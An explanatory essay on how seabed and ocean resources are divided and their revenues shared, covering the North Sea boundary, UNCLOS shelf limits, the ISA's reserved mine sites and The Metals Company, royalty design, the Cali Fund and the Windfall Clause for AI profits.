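The usual solution is unitisation, in which the owners run the whole field as one project and divide the output according to how much of the field lies on each side of the boundary. Where the wells are drilled then doesn't affect anyone's share. Britain and Norway prepared for this before they knew of any shared field. In Article 4 of their 1965 treaty, they promised to seek agreement on how to exploit a field that crossed the boundary and how to divide the proceeds. They did not set a formula, which would have been hard to choose without knowing what a field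 looked like.

In 1971 companies discovered the Frigg gas field, which straddles the line. In 1976 the two governments agreed to treat it as a single unit, with 60.82% of the gas for Norway and 39.18% for Britain. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate records 116 billion cubic metres of gas from Frigg as Norway's, which implies about 75 billion for Britain. The Statfjord oil field, discovered in 1974, also crosses the line, and the two countries did the same there, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Maritime boundaries*. They later signed a general agreement on shared fields, published by the UK Government as *Framework Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*. It includes a procedure for referring disputes to an expert.

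### Two hundred nautical miles

The negotiators of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea dropped the exploitability clause. Under Article 76, every coastal state has a continental shelf out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), regardless of how deep the water is or what anyone can extract there. States may also establish an exclusive economic zone of the same width, which covers fish as well as minerals.

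Where the continent's underwater edge extends further, the state can claim more. It first locates the foot of the continental slope, where the steep descent from the shelf levels out. It can then set its limit either 60 nautical miles beyond the foot or at the farthest point where the sediment is at least 1% as thick as the distance back to the foot. Under the second method, a point 200 kilometres beyond the foot needs at least 2 kilometres of sediment. The state may choose whichever method gives it the larger shelf, according to the Norwegian Government's *Continental shelf*. The shelf cannot extend more than 350 nautical miles from the coast or, on margins that qualify, 100 nautical miles past the point where the water is 2,500 metres deep.

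These rules depend on geology, so better mining equipment no longer moves the boundary. A state that wants more than 200 miles has to submit evidence to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of scientists. Norway did so in November 2006 for areas that included the Banana Hole, a stretch of the Norwegian and Greenland Seas more than 200 miles from any coast. Limits that a state sets on the basis of the commission's recommendations are final.

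The new limits greatly reduced the international seabed. Zones 200 miles wide enclose more than a third of the ocean, including most of the offshore oil and gas that geologists knew about at the time. A single inhabited island far from any other coast gives its state a zone of about 431,000 square kilometres, more than three times Norway's sector of the North Sea. Outer shelves reduced the Area further, though states that produce minerals there owe payments to the ISA. The old clause might have reduced the Area much more, because a literal reading would have let coastal states expand across the ocean floor once anyone could mine it. Under the new limits, these states accepted a fixed outer edge in exchange for a large amount of seabed at once.

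### Why the division held, and whom it left out

By the mid-1970s companies had found large fields and the oil shock of 1973–74 had raised prices, and Britain had a chance to break its 1965 boundary treaty with Norway. *Contentious Cartography*, an abstract on how the northern boundary was drawn, describes intense criticism of the treaty inside the British government. The critics thought Britain should have used the 1958 convention to confine Norway to a negligible shelf along its west coast. But in 1975 the Cabinet accepted the earlier line as a precedent and agreed to continue it northwards on the same principle. The two countries signed the extension in 1978.

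The 1965 rule therefore held even after the alternative to keeping it had become valuable. Britain also had a lot to lose by reopening it, because the same line secured Britain's own fields and oil companies would have hesitated to build platforms in disputed water. Only two governments had to agree, and the coordinates left little to argue about. Either government could stop an unlicensed platform, which is impossible to hide and needs supplies from shore. Each could also collect revenue from its own side without relying on the other, except in shared fields.

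Coastal ownership was not enough to produce this result. Norway and Russia accepted that the shelf of the Barents Sea belonged to the states beside it, but for decades they claimed the same large area. They settled the boundary only in 2010, by splitting the disputed area equally.

The division also held because the countries it excluded could not contest it. Truman's reasons all depend on having a coast, so Switzerland and Austria received none of the North Sea. More than 40 countries are landlocked today. Article 69 of the 1982 convention gives them a right to share in fishing a coastal neighbour's surplus stocks, on negotiated terms, but no right to its oil, gas or minerals. Their main stake in seabed minerals is in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where the valuable deposits lie in much deeper water.

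## Reserving mine sites for poorer countries in the deep seabed

Governments began negotiating over the deep ocean floor because of manganese nodules, also called polymetallic nodules. Most are about the size and shape of a potato, and they lie loose under 1,500 to 6,000 metres of water. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Scientists on the British ship *Challenger* discovered them in the 1870s, but few people thought of them as ore until the American engineer John Mero published *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* in 1965.

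Mero calculated that a company could mine, ship and process nodules for about $28.50 a ton and recover metals worth $40 to $100. He estimated that the Pacific held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use and enough cobalt for 200,000 years, while known reserves on land would last 100 years for nickel and 40 years for cobalt. But such profits might not last. By his figures, an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would produce twice as much cobalt and three times as much manganese as the country needed, and selling the surplus would push prices down.

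Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, repeated Mero's numbers to a United Nations committee on 1 November 1967. He called commercial exploitation "imminent" and described a submersible, already under construction, that would rake up nodules at depths of up to 4,000 metres (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). A US congressman had asked why Malta was in such a rush, arguing that new laws would deter investment before anyone had developed the technology. Pardo replied that existing law encouraged technologically advanced countries to take the seabed for themselves, and that governments should consider international control before this became irreversible. He also feared an arms race on the ocean floor and warned that cheap metal from nodules would hurt countries that depended on exporting minerals.

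Pardo expected large-scale exploitation within about a decade, but nearly sixty years later nobody is mining nodules commercially. His mistake probably helped his cause, because it made an abstract question about ownership look urgent.

Arvid Pardo proposed treating the seabed as the common heritage of mankind and creating a "special agency" to run it, as Odunton (2012), then secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), recounted. The General Assembly's Declaration of Principles of 17 December 1970 reflects his proposal (*Arvid Pardo*). Countries took another twelve years to agree on mining rules, which form Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. The ISA (2022) describes Part XI as the convention's largest part and the most difficult to negotiate. Industrial countries wanted the new agency to license companies, while many developing countries wanted it to do the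 mining itself. The compromise, known as the parallel system, allowed both.

### One site to mine and one to give away

The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the 1982 rules beside later changes. Under Annex III, an application works as follows:

1. A company with a sponsoring state surveys the seabed and applies for an area large and valuable enough for two mines. The area may be in several pieces.
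2. The company divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. It gives the ISA all its data on both parts, including maps, samples, the abundance of nodules and their metal content.
3. The ISA has 45 days to choose one part. It can take another 45 if it asks an independent expert whether the company has submitted all the required data.
4. The company signs a contract for the other part, and the ISA's choice becomes a reserved area.

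For nodules, the two parts together can cover up to 150,000 square kilometres, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), so each half can be nearly as large as Scotland. The ISA holds the reserved halves in a "site bank" (International Seabed Authority, 2019). The Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the ISA, has first choice of them. If it declines a site, a developing country can apply for it, and so can a company that such a country sponsors and "effectively" controls. Applicants for cobalt-rich crusts, a different seabed mineral, can choose whether to contribute a reserved area.

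This is how two children share a cake when one cuts it and the other chooses a slice. If an area is worth 200 in total and the ISA knows what each part is worth, a company that divides it into parts worth 120 and 80 will be left with the 80, so it should divide the area into parts of equal value.

The ISA mostly knows what the company tells it, but ignorance alone does not put it at a disadvantage. If it chooses between the 120 and the 80 by tossing a coin, it can expect

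½ × 120 + ½ × 80 = 100.

The company receives 100 on average however it divides the area. A company that dislikes risk also has a reason to divide it equally. If its utility is the square root of what it receives, an equal division gives it a utility of √100 = 10, while an even chance of 160 or 40 gives it an average utility of about 9.5.

This protection disappears if the company can predict the choice. Let the richer part be worth 100 + *d* and the poorer part 100 − *d*, and let *q* be the probability that the ISA takes the poorer one. The reserved area is then worth, on average,

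100 − (2*q* − 1)*d*.

If a coin toss decides which part is reserved, *q* is one half and the reserved area is worth 100 on average. If the company can steer the ISA to the poorer part nine times out of ten, the reserved area is worth 84 on average when the two parts are worth 120 and 80, and 60 when they are worth 150 and 50.

The company can use its data to do this. If the ISA always takes the part with the higher reported value, the company can report 101 for the part worth 80 and 99 for the part worth 120. The ISA would then do better to ignore the data and toss a coin. The company might not have to lie, because it could take fewer samples from the part it hopes to keep and leave the best patches there undiscovered.

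Some evidence suggests that the reserved areas are good ones. According to The New York Times' *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure* (2022), Gerard Barron, chief executive of The Metals Company, said most people would count his company's sites among "the best areas out there". Many of those sites are in reserved areas. Barron had an interest in praising the sites, but he had also chosen to invest in them.

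### Money, technology and a limit on production

A mine site is worth much less to a government without ships and engineers than to a company that has them. The 1982 negotiators therefore required others to help the recipients of reserved sites. The Enterprise itself was to mine the seabed and to transport, process and sell the metals. The convention's member states had to fund the Enterprise's first mine.

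Contractors also had to share their technology. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, it could require contractors to license the technology they were using, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". If someone else owned the technology, contractors had to get the owner's written promise to license it to the Enterprise, or stop using it. A developing country that applied for the reserved half of a contractor's area could make similar demands. These duties were to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

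To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, the negotiators limited seabed production for up to 25 years. The ceiling depended on the trend in world nickel consumption. Miners could supply all the growth from the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60% of the growth after that. If consumption began at 1 million tonnes and grew by 3% a year, it would rise by about 159,000 tonnes in the first five years and by another 35,000 in the sixth. The ceiling in the first year of mining would be

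159,000 + 0.6 × 35,000 = 180,000 tonnes.

The first 38,000 tonnes belonged to the Enterprise, and no other mine could produce more than 46,500. That left room for three other mines of the maximum size. The ceiling would have helped countries that exported nickel, but it would also have reduced the income from seabed mining that all countries were supposed to share.

Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference was to examine whether the system had worked, including whether miners had used the reserved areas as effectively as the others. If members could not agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters had ratified the amendments, they would bind every member, including those that had voted against them. Existing contracts would not change.

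### What the 1994 agreement took away

The United States led the opposition to these terms. Reagan refused to join the convention, objecting that it gave developing countries too much authority and put American businesses at a disadvantage, according to The New York Times. Britain and West Germany did not sign in 1982 either. *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"* (Van Dyke and Yuen, 1982) discusses the Reagan administration's "reappraisal" of the American position and the practical difficulties American companies would face if they mined without the convention's protection.

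The developing countries had won strong terms in the treaty but needed industrial countries to pay for them. Without rich members, the Enterprise would have had little capital, and the duty to share technology would have been worthless if the companies that owned the technology stayed outside the treaty. After four years of consultations at the United Nations, governments adopted a new agreement in July 1994, which prevails where it conflicts with Part XI.

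| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the Enterprise | Member states fund its first mine | No state has to fund any of its mines |
| Running the Enterprise | A separate organ that can mine alone | The ISA's secretariat performs its functions at first, and its first mines must be joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must license it on request | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and the ISA can ask contractors to cooperate |
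| Production | A ceiling based on nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies and a fund to assist land-based producers in developing countries |
| Reviewing the rules | A conference 15 years after mining begins, which can adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote | A review at any time if the ISA's Council recommends one, with Council approval needed for amendments |
| Unused reserved areas | No deadline for the Enterprise | After 15 years, the company that gave up the site can apply for it if it offers the Enterprise a partnership |

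The agreement also created a Finance Committee, which makes recommendations on the ISA's budget and on how to share the proceeds of mining. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the five largest contributors to the budget have seats on it until the ISA can cover its own costs. Any of the five can therefore block a recommendation. The assistance fund for land-based producers can draw only on voluntary contributions and on what is left of contractors' payments after the ISA covers its administrative costs, so it will probably have little money in the early years of mining.

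Companies that had explored before the convention came into force had an easier route to a contract. The ISA had to treat them as financially and technically qualified if their sponsor certified that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, with a tenth of it on the site they wanted.

The deadlines for using a site are weak, so a company can keep one for decades without mining it. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the contractor can then ask for extensions of up to five years at a time. The ISA must grant them if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations and economic conditions do not yet justify mining.

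The 15-year limit on reserved areas has not taken effect. It starts when the ISA reserves a site or when the Enterprise begins to work independently of the secretariat, whichever is later. If the Enterprise became independent in 2030, no company could use this rule to reclaim a site before 2045.

The method of dividing sites survived almost unchanged, so developing countries kept their claim to half of each area, but they lost most of the help that would have let them mine it.

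### How a mining company obtained reserved sites

In 2007 executives of Nautilus Minerals, a seabed-mining company, visited the ISA's headquarters in Jamaica and reviewed its records on the reserved areas. According to emails and letters obtained by The New York Times, David Heydon, who became the company's chief executive, then thanked the ISA for the data, which included a spreadsheet of the grade and abundance of nodules at individual sampling stations. He also asked the ISA to set aside three of the four most promising locations while Nautilus looked for a country to sponsor it.

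Nautilus found its sponsors in the Pacific. Nauru, which has about 11,000 people and had only a tiny environmental agency, sponsored a company that signed an exploration contract with the ISA in 2011. A company sponsored by Tonga followed in 2012, and Kiribati sponsored a third contract in 2015. The rights passed through changes of ownership to DeepGreen, which bought some of Nautilus's assets. In 2021 DeepGreen merged with an investment company to form The Metals Company, based in Vancouver.

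By 2022 The Metals Company had rights under three of the seven exploration contracts that the ISA had issued in reserved areas. Those three contracts covered nearly half of the 200,000 square miles that the ISA had allocated there. The company's arrangement with Kiribati has since ended.

The limits in Annex III meant to prevent monopolies would not have stopped this. They restrict how many nodule sites a single state can hold or sponsor, and they count only sites outside the reserved areas. A company can therefore collect reserved sites through several sponsors without reaching the limits.

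### What a sponsor has to do

Sponsorship looked risky for a country as small as Nauru, because a serious accident at sea might cost more than its government could pay. In 2010 Nauru asked for the law to be clarified, and the ISA's Council put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

In their advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the judges said that a sponsor's main duty is due diligence. A sponsor has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, but it does not guarantee that the company will obey. A contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor must also take a precautionary approach to environmental harm and make sure the company assesses its impact. A sponsor that meets its own duties isn't liable, so the damage might go unpaid if the company ran out of money. The judges suggested a trust fund to cover such cases.

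They also held that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duties. Otherwise companies could set up subsidiaries in whichever country had the weakest rules.

The opinion made sponsorship affordable by limiting the risk for governments that regulate properly. But Nauru and Tonga still lacked the staff to inspect a mine four kilometres under the sea. Both countries adopted mining rules only after the contracts were in place. Lord Fusitu'a, then a member of Tonga's parliament, told The New York Times that in 2014 he had less than an hour to review his country's regulations.

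### The terms, and the charge of capture

A community leader in Tonga said The Metals Company had agreed to pay the country $2 for each ton it mined. The New York Times put this at less than 0.5 percent of the material's estimated value, which implies a value of more than $400 a ton. The company would not confirm the figure, and Barron would not say what Nauru would receive. The company expected to earn $31 billion over the project's 25-year life. It would also owe the ISA a royalty, but the ISA had not yet set the rate.

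One would expect the fee to be low because the sponsors are in a weak bargaining position. A company that already has capital, equipment and survey data needs only one sponsor, and any developing country in the ISA can fill that role. If a site is worth 100 to the company and sponsorship costs a government 1, a government that asks for 30 can lose the deal to another that accepts 20, and so on down towards 1. The convention reserved the sites for developing countries as a group. If it had assigned them to particular countries, a government with a good site could have made companies compete for it.

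Critics say the arrangement defeats the purpose of the reserved areas. Klaas Willaert, a maritime lawyer who has served as a Belgian delegate to the ISA, called it a "legal loophole". The dispute is largely about what it means for a developing country to have "effective control" of the company it sponsors. The Metals Company's subsidiaries operated through foundations that the company controlled, with one permanent employee on each island, while staff in Australia, Canada and the United States ran the project. The company replied that Nauru and Tonga had effective control because their environmental agencies regulated the work.

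The company's reading is hard to fit with the rest of Annex III. Every sponsor already has to regulate its contractor, so on this reading the extra requirement for reserved areas would add nothing. Under another clause, if nationals of a second state effectively control an applicant, that state must sponsor it too. That clause makes more sense if control includes ownership and management. If it does, a subsidiary run from Canada would need Canada's sponsorship and might not qualify for a reserved area.

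But a strict reading could leave the reserved areas unused. Odunton argued in 2011 that partnerships with commercial companies were the "only realistic option" for most developing countries, since nobody had created a working Enterprise. Barron argued similarly about Nauru, saying it had few other economic opportunities, and denied that the country was anyone's puppet. The governments of Nauru and Tonga declined to comment to The New York Times, but Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, had told the ISA in a letter that mining would benefit his country financially and help bring about a carbon-neutral future.

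A separate accusation, about the data, concerns the ISA more than the company. Developing countries were supposed to see detailed information about certain reserved areas before companies did, but a company saw it first and then chose its sponsors. In 2012 an ISA scientist sent a Nautilus consultant another copy of the data and wrote that it was "supposed to be classified". Three former senior staff members and a member of the ISA's Council believed that some of the sharing broke the ISA's rules, but they did not suggest that the company had acted improperly by asking.

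The ISA's lawyers denied that it had ever shared confidential data improperly or unlawfully. They said it was normal for staff to discuss possible applications with contractors. Michael Lodge, who was the ISA's legal counsel at the time and later its secretary-general, said the ISA had published summaries of some data to attract interest in mining. In emails from 2011, he reasoned that this allowed the ISA to share at least part of what Nautilus wanted. That argument is weaker for the results from individual sampling stations, which the ISA had said in 2000 it would not share outside the organisation.

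Nobody has sold metal from the reserved areas, so it is too early to say who will profit. If mining began under the reported contract terms, this would be a clear case of capture, because The Metals Company would keep nearly all the profit from sites set aside for poorer countries. Some people have already benefited from the prospect of mining. Barron received $14.2 million in salary and stock options in 2021, and the company said it donated $140,600 to community and social programmes in Nauru and Tonga that year.

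The Enterprise has not provided an alternative. In 2022 The New York Times reported that it had never started operating. Under the 1994 agreement, the ISA's Council has to consider making the Enterprise independent when the Council approves another party's mining plan or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Council has approved no mining plans, because the ISA has not finished its mining regulations. If the Enterprise begins work, it will have to choose from the reserved areas that other contractors have not taken.

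## Promising a share of revenue before there is any

Many countries that could claim a reserved mine site cannot mine it, but they could still benefit from money. The negotiators of the 1982 convention therefore also promised shares of revenue from the Area and from the parts of the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast.

### Payments for the outer shelf

The outer-shelf payments were part of a bargain. Countries with wide continental margins wanted the minerals beyond 200 miles. Landlocked countries and others with little seabed wanted every shelf to end there, which would have made the Area larger. The countries with wide margins got that seabed and agreed to share the revenue from it.

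Under Article 82 of the United Nations convention, the coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

Suppose a field produces oil worth $1 billion a year for 20 years:

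- In years 1 to 5, the state pays nothing.
- In years 6 to 11, it pays 1% + 2% + 3% + 4% + 5% + 6% of a year's production, or $210 million.
- In years 12 to 20, it pays 7% nine times, or $630 million.

The total is $840 million, which is 4.2% of the $20 billion that the field produces.

The state would pay a smaller share on most oil fields, because output usually peaks early and then declines. If production started at $1 billion a year and fell by 10% annually, the field would yield about $8.8 billion over 20 years. The state would pay about $223 million, or 2.5%.

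No country appears to have paid anything yet. The Canadian government expects Bay du Nord, a proposed oil project off Newfoundland, to be the first in the world to trigger the payments, according to CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026). Equinor, the Norwegian company developing it with BP, expected to make its final investment decision in 2027. If production began in 2031, the first payment would be for 2036, 54 years after states signed the convention.

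In March 2026 Canada agreed to cover the payments itself, which provincial officials said could reach $1 billion. Article 82 makes the state liable but leaves it free to recover the money from the companies. The offshore regulator had mentioned the obligation in notices to companies bidding for exploration rights, so they could have allowed for it in their offers. Danielle LaBrash, an analyst at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, called Canada's decision a subsidy. The decision doesn't change how much other countries will receive, but Canadian taxpayers will pay it instead of the oil companies.

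### Royalties and profit shares in the Area

The convention has no comparable schedule for minerals from the Area. Under the 1994 agreement, the rates must fall within the range that mines on land pay. Wilde (2026), in *An equalization measure for deep-seabed mining in the Area*, recommends comparing seabed and land rates by effective tax rate, which is a mine's total payments to governments divided by its total profits over the life of the mine.

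The ISA has to choose the type of charge as well as the rate. A royalty is a percentage of the metal's value, while a profit share is a percentage of what remains after costs. Suppose a mine sells metal worth 100 a year and costs 80 to run. A 7.5% royalty comes to 7.5, which is 37.5% of the mine's profit of 20. If costs rise to 90, the same royalty takes 75% of the profit, whereas a 25% profit share still takes 25%. Royalties bring in money from the start and are easier to check, but they can make a barely profitable mine unprofitable. Profit shares avoid that problem but give the company a reason to report low profits.

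The International Seabed Authority (ISA) commissioned a financial model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to compare these options. In that model, the ISA explained in 2022, the higher royalty or the profit share begins after about five years, when the miner has recovered its costs. The African Group, the bloc of African states in the ISA, objected to the rates that the early modelling produced. It argued that they protected the miners' returns and left too little for mankind, on whose behalf the ISA holds the minerals.

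Delegates still haven't agreed on rates. IGF's *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area* (2026), a presentation by an intergovernmental forum on mining policy, tests one possible set of rates on NORI-D, a project of The Metals Company that Nauru sponsors. The royalty is 2.5% of the value of the metal in the nodules for five years and 7.5% afterwards. Refiners can't recover all the metal, so the higher rate equals a little over 10% of the value of the nodules themselves. The model adds a 25% profit share and assumes that the sponsoring state charges 25% income tax.

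On these terms, governments would receive about 46% of the project's profits, with 27% going to the ISA and 19% to the sponsor. A lower royalty, starting at 1.25% and rising to 5%, would reduce the ISA's share to 18% but raise the sponsor's to 21.5%, because the sponsor would have more profit to tax. A sponsor therefore has a financial reason to side with its company against a high royalty.

The estimates behind these percentages have changed a great deal. In 2023 the IGF put a typical mine's cash flow at $30.6 billion before tax, from 95 million tonnes of nodules. The company's newer figures for NORI-D are $13.6 billion from 118 million tonnes. The IGF thinks governments' share of the profits could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on prices, output and costs. Some delegates also want a royalty to cover environmental damage, and an extra 10% for this would raise the government share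 from 46% to 77%.

### Stopping sponsors from undercutting each other

The profit share would reduce the pressure on developing countries to compete for a company's sponsorship by offering low taxes, because the company could subtract the tax it paid to its sponsor from the share it owed. For example, a company with a profit of 1,000 would owe a profit share of 250, minus any tax its sponsor had collected on the same profit.

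- If it has paid the sponsor 250, it owes the ISA no profit share.
- If it has paid the sponsor 100, it owes the ISA 150.
- If it has paid the sponsor nothing, it owes the ISA 250.

The company pays 250 in every case, so it gains nothing by choosing a sponsor with a lower tax. A government in Nauru's position could charge up to 25% without losing the company to a sponsor that charges less.

The model also allows for the cost of capital by increasing a company's accumulated losses by 10% a year. A company that spends 100 in its first year and earns 150 in its second would owe the profit share on 40 (150 − 110), which comes to 10.

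The ISA's Council agreed in principle to an equalisation measure in March 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. The Council has not settled the details, including possible exemptions for the Enterprise.

Subcontractors could weaken the measure. The Metals Company plans to rely on them heavily, and any profit they make reduces the profit on which the sponsor and the ISA can levy charges. If a subcontractor belongs to the same group, the company can shift profits to it by overpaying for its services.

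Companies can also profit from selling mining rights before anyone mines. The Council is considering a charge on these gains. Unlike most revenue shares, it could raise money before the feasibility date. Governments often tax such gains from mining rights on land. The IGF found at least 28 countries that tax a sale even when it is made through shares in a foreign company that owns the mine.

### Dividing the proceeds among countries

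Even a large mine would produce modest sums for each country. The Metals Company's figures for NORI-D imply average sales of about $3.1 billion a year, and a 7.5% royalty on that would raise about $230 million. If the ISA's 172 member states divided it equally, each would get about $1.3 million, before the ISA deducted its own costs.

The ISA's Finance Committee has considered formulas that use population and income. In a simple version, each country's share is proportional to

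*N* × (*A* / *y*)^*e*,

where *N* is its population, *y* is its income per person, *A* is the average income per person across all members, and *e* sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. Take two countries with 20 million people each, one with an income of $50,000 per person and the other with $1,000. They would divide $100 million as follows:

| Value of *e* | Rich country | Poor country |
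|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $12.4 million | $87.6 million |
| 1 | $2 million | $98 million |

When *e* is 1, the poor country receives about $4.90 per person. At that rate, a country with Nauru's 11,000 people would receive only about $54,000. Small island states therefore have reason to want part of the money divided equally among countries, which would leave less for populous countries.

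In July 2026 the Finance Committee was also considering a "common heritage fund" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). It could pay for shared projects instead of paying each government directly. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns for a moratorium on mining, says the ISA's approach dilutes equitable sharing into "deferred redistribution".

### Genetic data and the high seas

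Seabed miners have no revenue to share yet, but companies that use genetic data already earn large profits. They use digital sequence information, which is data from the genes of plants, animals and microbes, to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. Anyone can download this data free from public databases. In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund to collect payments from these companies. The members' list of relevant sectors includes artificial intelligence services.

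The suggested payment is 1% of a company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $3 billion would owe $30 million based on profits or $10 million based on revenue. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. Raising that much at the 0.1% rate would require payments from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion.

By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Only one of them, the British firm TierraViva AI, paid in 2025, giving $1,000. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records that the fund held $997 at the end of that year, after $7 of interest and a $10 administrative fee.

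Payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A policy adviser at another organisation said that no country had passed or was even discussing a law to encourage contributions. Companies that pay can receive a certificate, but they worry that national authorities won't recognise it and will charge them again. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objects to the design, which it says overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

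Governments discussed the fund at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where they agreed on all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and invited views on charging only for products that use the data. Under the draft, half the money would go to developing countries, with 20% of that half divided equally, 10% by income and 70% by an index of biodiversity. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. But the draft allowed no payouts before the next conference, in 2028, unless the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

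The high-seas biodiversity agreement, adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026, covers genetic material from marine life outside national waters. Its negotiators postponed the decision on whether to charge a percentage of sales. In the meantime, each developed country that joins must pay a special fund half as much as it contributes to the agreement's regular budget. This can raise money before anyone sells a product, but the amount depends on the cost of running the agreement, not on the value of the resource.

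### A promise about AI profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign contracts promising to give away part of any extraordinary profits. O'Keefe defined a windfall in a Future of Life Institute interview (*Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*) as annual profits above 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The share given away would rise in brackets, like an income tax.

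Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company must give away 20% of any annual profit between 1% and 10% of world output, which is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the company makes a profit of $900 billion, it owes nothing. If it makes $3 trillion, it owes 20% of the $2 trillion above the threshold, or $400 billion. No company has ever made enough profit in a year to owe anything on these terms.

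Making the promise early costs a company little. If it sees one chance in a thousand of owing that $400 billion, the expected cost is $400 million, and it may gain some goodwill in return. Once it earns $3 trillion, breaking the promise saves it the full $400 billion. The company might not have to break the promise openly, because it could move profits to an affiliate that never signed, much as a seabed miner could use a subcontractor.

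OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said anything above the limits would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when large profits had become much easier to imagine, OpenAI removed the limits and instead gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares. The nonprofit gained an immediately valuable asset but gave up its claim to everything above the limits. Governments have been more cautious about charging for AI's benefits. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and skills, but did not tie contributions to companies' profits.

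### Who pays, and what happens if they refuse

| Scheme | Base | Rate | Trigger | Collector | Penalty for non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 82 | Production on the outer shelf | 1% rising to 7% | Sixth year of production | The ISA, from the coastal state | None in the article |
| ISA payments (under discussion) | Value of metal, and profit | 2.5% then 7.5% royalty; 25% profit share, minus tax paid to the sponsor | Commercial mining | The ISA, from the company | Interest; possible loss of the contract |
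| Cali Fund | Company profits or revenue | 1% or 0.1% | Use of genetic data | A United Nations trust fund | None |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement | A developed country's budget contribution | 50%, until members agree on a replacement | Joining the agreement | A special fund | A compliance committee that cannot punish |
| Windfall Clause | Company profits | Rises in brackets | Profits above 1% of world output | Whoever the contract names | A lawsuit |

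The ISA has already had trouble collecting much smaller sums from governments. A member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in July 2026 that 49 members had been behind for at least two years, and that six of them had paid nothing since joining the convention. A government facing a $1 billion bill under Article 82 would have much more to gain by not paying.

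The ISA probably has more power over companies, because they need its contract to mine under the convention. Canada (2025) proposed charging interest on late royalties at five percentage points above an international benchmark rate for the first 30 days, and ten points above it for the next 60. But this would deter late payment only by a company that still wanted the ISA's contract. The IGF points out that The Metals Company's studies of NORI-D already assume the company will mine under American law and pay 21% federal income tax and application fees, but no royalty to the ISA.

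## Mining the deep seabed outside the treaty

The Metals Company hopes to mine under an American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Congress passed it in 1980, two years before the Law of the Sea Convention was adopted, while governments were still arguing over who should control the seabed. Derrig and Hassanali (2025), in *Understanding Executive Order 14285*, describe the Act as a backstop. Companies needed to know that they could keep the sites they explored, so Congress offered them American licences until a treaty came into force. Congress expected the United States to join the treaty, whose rules would then replace the Act.

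The Act covers only nodules. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's ocean and weather agency, issues exploration licences and commercial recovery permits, which are for companies that want to sell what they collect. If two companies want the same site, the first to file a licence application that substantially meets the requirements has priority. A licence holder that meets the other conditions is entitled to a permit. NOAA explains in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that this protects companies that have paid for years of exploration without income.

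Congress also stated that the United States was not claiming sovereignty, exclusive rights or ownership over any part of the deep seabed. This limits the value of a licence, because NOAA can keep other Americans off a licensed site but has no authority over a French or Japanese company that wants to mine there.

### How industrial countries recognised each other's licences

Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan solved this problem by passing similar laws and recognising foreign licences. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany signed an agreement on nodules in 1982. In 1984, they reached an understanding with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Lawyers call the result the Reciprocating States Regime.

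These countries did not need the rest of the world to recognise their licences. Suppose companies from only four countries have the technology to mine. A licence from one country keeps out that country's other companies. If the other three countries recognise the licence, it keeps out every other company that could mine the site. Derrig and Hassanali think this made the system viable, and that the miners could probably have sold their metal.

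In 1984 NOAA issued four exploration licences, all in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody mined there commercially, because the costs were still too high. By the formula *V* − *C* − *B*, the outside option had a negative value as a mining business. But a licence preserved a company's place at little cost in case prices rose, and it let industrial countries stay out of the convention while their companies still held some rights.

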